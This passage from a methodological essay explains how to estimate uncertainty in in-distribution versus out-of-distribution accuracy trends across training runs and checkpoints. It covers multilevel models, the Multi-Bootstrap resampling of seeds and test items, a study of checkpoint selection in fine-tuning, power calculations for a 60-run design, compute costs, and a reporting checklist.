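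The errors of neighbouring checkpoints may still be correlated after the regression accounts for their training run. Hamaker and Grasman warn that ignoring this correlation can bias the standard errors, and standard software can include it in the error term. Adding the previous checkpoint's OOD accuracy as a predictor is riskier. In Hamaker and Grasman's simulations of such a model, which had people in place of training runs and subtracted each person's average, a true effect of 0.3 was estimated at about 0.23.

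Machine learning researchers already use multilevel models. *DECoVaC* (2019) proposed one with levels for the model, optimiser, settings, seed and rerun. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023) used them to calculate what share of the variation in scores reflects real differences rather than noise. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits one to 29,923 results from 54 models on nine benchmarks. Robustness researchers could use the same software.

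### Resampling runs and test items together

Researchers who bootstrap an ID/OOD trend should resample whole runs, with all their checkpoints. Resampling individual checkpoints treats them as independent and gives confidence intervals that are too narrow. For a claim about new configurations, researchers should resample whole configurations, with all their seeds.

The test items are a sample too. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, developed a method called the Multi-Bootstrap that covers both sources of uncertainty. They pretrained 25 copies of BERT with different seeds. To estimate the average accuracy of such models, the method takes these steps:

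1. Draw 25 seeds at random from the 25, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw a test set of the original size in the same way from the test items.
3. Calculate the accuracy of each drawn model on the drawn items, and average over the models.
4. Repeat many times. The spread of the averages shows the uncertainty.

With *n* seeds and *q* test items, each repetition calculates

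(1/*n*) Σⱼ (1/*q*) Σᵢ score(item *i*, model *j*),

where both sums run over the drawn models and items. If an experiment compares each pretrained model before and after some change, both versions must use the same drawn seeds. If the two sets of models are unrelated, the method draws seeds separately for each but keeps the same items.

Sellam and colleagues applied this to gender bias in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. They measured bias as the correlation, across 60 occupations, between a model's gender associations and employment statistics. They compared two ways of reducing the bias with text in which they had swapped the gendered pronouns, a short extra period of pretraining and pretraining from scratch. Pretraining from scratch gave a bias score 0.064 lower than the extra pretraining did.

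| What the bootstrap resampled | *p*-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Seeds and occupations | 0.132 |

The result looks strong if the 60 occupations are the only ones of interest, but weak if they represent occupations in general. Most claims about OOD accuracy are meant to apply beyond the cases tested, so the last row is the relevant one for them.

For an ID/OOD plot, each repetition would draw runs, ID items and OOD items, recalculate the accuracies and refit the slopes. The theorem that Sellam and colleagues prove covers only averages, so it does not extend to slopes. Drawing new ID items also adds measurement noise, which flattens the slope when the models have almost equal ID accuracy and leaves the interval centred too close to zero.

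Bootstrapping is unreliable with few runs. For the mean of five roughly normal scores, the usual bootstrap interval is about 63% as wide as the standard *t*-interval, which accounts for small sample size. With 20 scores, it is about 91% as wide.

### A study of checkpoint selection

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) applied many of these principles in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They asked whether a developer can use a limited number of validation questions to find a checkpoint better than the last one. They did not test on shifted data, so their results provide little evidence about robustness, but the same design would work for robustness studies.

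Their main collection has 1,038 checkpoints from 75 fine-tuning runs in 24 configurations. The models range from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and come from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The tasks are mathematics and everyday reasoning. Most configurations have three seeds, and the team saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and at the end of each run. Within a run, the best and worst checkpoints typically differed by 3.5 percentage points.

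Chang and colleagues split the test items into two halves to see how much of this variation a developer could exploit. They picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half, then compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. They repeated this for 200 random splits, using each half in turn to pick the checkpoint. On the half used for picking, the chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on average. On the other half, it led by 0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.34. Almost all of the gain came from choosing and scoring on the same items. The same effect could inflate some of the OOD peaks that Jin and colleagues report.

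In their other analyses, they used separate questions for choosing and for scoring. They tested three rules:

- Answer accuracy picks the checkpoint with the most correct answers.
- Agreement picks the checkpoint that most often gives the commonest answer among all the checkpoints of its run, which requires no answer key.
- Lowest loss picks the checkpoint that assigns the highest probability to the reference answers.

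The table gives the differences in test accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The full set had 305 to 313 validation examples for mathematics and 1,024 for everyday reasoning.

| Task and rule | Full set instead of 32 examples | Compared with lowest loss | Compared with the final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, accuracy | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
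| Mathematics, agreement | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| Everyday reasoning, accuracy | +0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
| Everyday reasoning, agreement | +0.27 (0.17 to 0.37) | +1.08 (0.50 to 1.50) | +0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |

More validation data improved both rules. Both beat choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss, but neither clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint. Lowest loss was a poor rule (0.70 points worse than the last checkpoint in mathematics), so a paper that compared a new rule only with lowest loss would have reported a success.

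Chang and colleagues call the gains over the final checkpoint unresolved and do not claim that the rules are equivalent to keeping that checkpoint. For mathematics, however, the intervals make an average gain of more than about 0.4 points unlikely. Selection by accuracy helped in 9 of the 19 mathematics configurations and hurt in 10.

They first averaged repeated draws of validation questions within each run, so that the repeats did not count as extra evidence, and then calculated the intervals by resampling whole configurations with all their seeds. When they resampled the test questions in a separate analysis, the pattern in mathematics was the same.

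The mathematics analysis was post hoc, on existing runs. For everyday reasoning, the team trained 12 new runs in four configurations. They fixed the whole protocol before training and chose the checkpoints before scoring them on 4,000 separate test questions. The second half of the table is therefore the better evidence, although its intervals are too narrow because a bootstrap over four configurations is unreliable. A *t*-interval for the 0.87-point gain from more validation data would start around 0.1 instead of 0.55, which still excludes zero.

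Another weakness is that the team did not fully cross models, tasks and training lengths, so the results cannot show which of these causes a difference. Many configurations also share a model family, which makes them less independent than the bootstrap requires. A robustness study would mainly need to add a shifted test set, again with separate items for choosing and scoring.

In one check, they kept only every fourth checkpoint, which reduced the average from about 14 per run to 5. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss still gave worse results than using the final one. Saving checkpoints more often may therefore not be worth the extra storage and testing.

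### What 60 runs can detect

Suppose a team has the resources for 60 training runs, with ten checkpoints from each. It might train 10 configurations at two training lengths with three seeds each, or 30 configurations at one length with two seeds each.

The chance of detecting an effect depends on how much runs vary, which a small pilot study can estimate. Suppose the within-run slope has a standard deviation of 1 across runs, and half of this variance lies between configurations. Suppose also that the effect of run length on effective robustness has a standard deviation of 1 point across configurations. The first three rows of the table show the smallest effect each plan would detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level.

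| Question | 10 configurations × 2 lengths × 3 seeds | 30 configurations × 1 length × 2 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Average slope within runs | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Correlation between ID and OOD accuracy across configurations | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Average effect of run length | 1.0 point | cannot be estimated |
| Highest plausible failure rate if no run fails | 5% | 5% |

The first entry follows from the design effect, which is 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5 because each configuration in the first plan has six runs. The 60 runs therefore give about as much information as 17 independent ones, and the standard error of the average slope is 1/√17 ≈ 0.24. A study with ten configurations detects an effect 80% of the time if the effect is about 3.1 standard errors from zero.

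Either plan would easily detect a trend as tight as the ones on CIFAR-10. The second plan could barely detect the average rank correlation of 0.49 that Wenzel and colleagues found, and the first would usually miss it. Neither would reliably detect a gentle within-run slope of −0.3.

The second plan is better for most questions because new configurations add more information than new seeds. The first plan is better if run length matters or if some recipes succeed only with some seeds. If half of a recipe's runs fail, two runs will have the same outcome half the time, which hides the problem, while six runs will all have the same outcome only 3% of the time.

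Neither plan gives much information about the slope between seeds, because seeds of one configuration have almost the same ID accuracy. The first plan also cannot separate the effect of longer training from that of learning-rate decay without additional runs at a constant learning rate. If the team wants to claim effective robustness for one new model, the bootstrap has to include the models that set the baseline, because the baseline is also uncertain.

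### Cost, and models trained only once

Repeated training takes a lot of compute. Sellam and colleagues estimate that each of their 25 BERT models took about 1,728 hours of processor time on Google's TPU chips, or 43,200 hours in total. BERT is tiny by current standards. They released the models, along with 140 intermediate checkpoints from five of the runs, so that other researchers could study seeds without repeating the training. Fine-tuning a shared set of pretrained models takes much less compute than pretraining new ones. A team can also store fewer checkpoints to save money, and train more runs.

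Small models can only partly stand in for large ones. For example, Ren and colleagues saw a late recovery in their largest model but not in their smallest. A study of small models can help to plan a larger study, but its slopes may not hold for large models.

The largest models usually have only one pretraining run. Sellam and colleagues distinguish a model from the procedure that produced it, and a single run supports claims only about the model. Researchers can still resample test items to estimate its accuracy on new items from the same distributions, fine-tune it with several seeds to measure how fine-tuning changes it, and describe how its OOD accuracy changed during training. They cannot show that its architecture or training recipe makes models robust, since another pretraining seed might have given a different result.

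Small differences can also matter within a single run. In one of the weight-change experiments by Liu and colleagues, the top next-token prediction of an altered copy of a small language model differed from the original's in 35.7% of cases after 200 steps, although the loss was almost the same. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the figure was about 2%, and benchmark accuracy changed by less than 0.75 points on average. Overall accuracy may therefore be fairly stable even when individual answers are not, but neither experiment measured accuracy on a shifted version of the task.

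If nobody can repeat the large run, researchers can restart it from a saved checkpoint with the remaining data in a different order. Because these branches share most of their training, they will probably understate how much full runs differ, but they are better than no estimate. Another option is to compare the single model with repeated runs of a similar one. Sellam and colleagues compared the original BERT with 25 runs of their own. It fell within the range of those runs on most tasks, but scored higher than all of them on one and lower than all of them on a question-answering benchmark. Such comparisons call for caution, because slight differences in the training setup could explain these results as well as chance could.

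### Reporting checklist

A paper that reports an ID/OOD trend should include:

- the population of models, and the rule for drawing configurations from it
- separate counts of configurations, seeds, runs and checkpoints
- the planned length and learning-rate schedule of every run
- the checkpoint grid and any selection rule, with a note on whether the team fixed them in advance
- the number of runs the team excluded, and why
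- which models the team trained only to fill sparse parts of the plot
- which models set the baseline, if the paper claims effective robustness
- which test items the team used for choosing models and which for scoring them
- a plot of each run, with the within-run and between-run slopes
- what the confidence intervals resample: items, runs, configurations or a combination
- results for every OOD test the team tried
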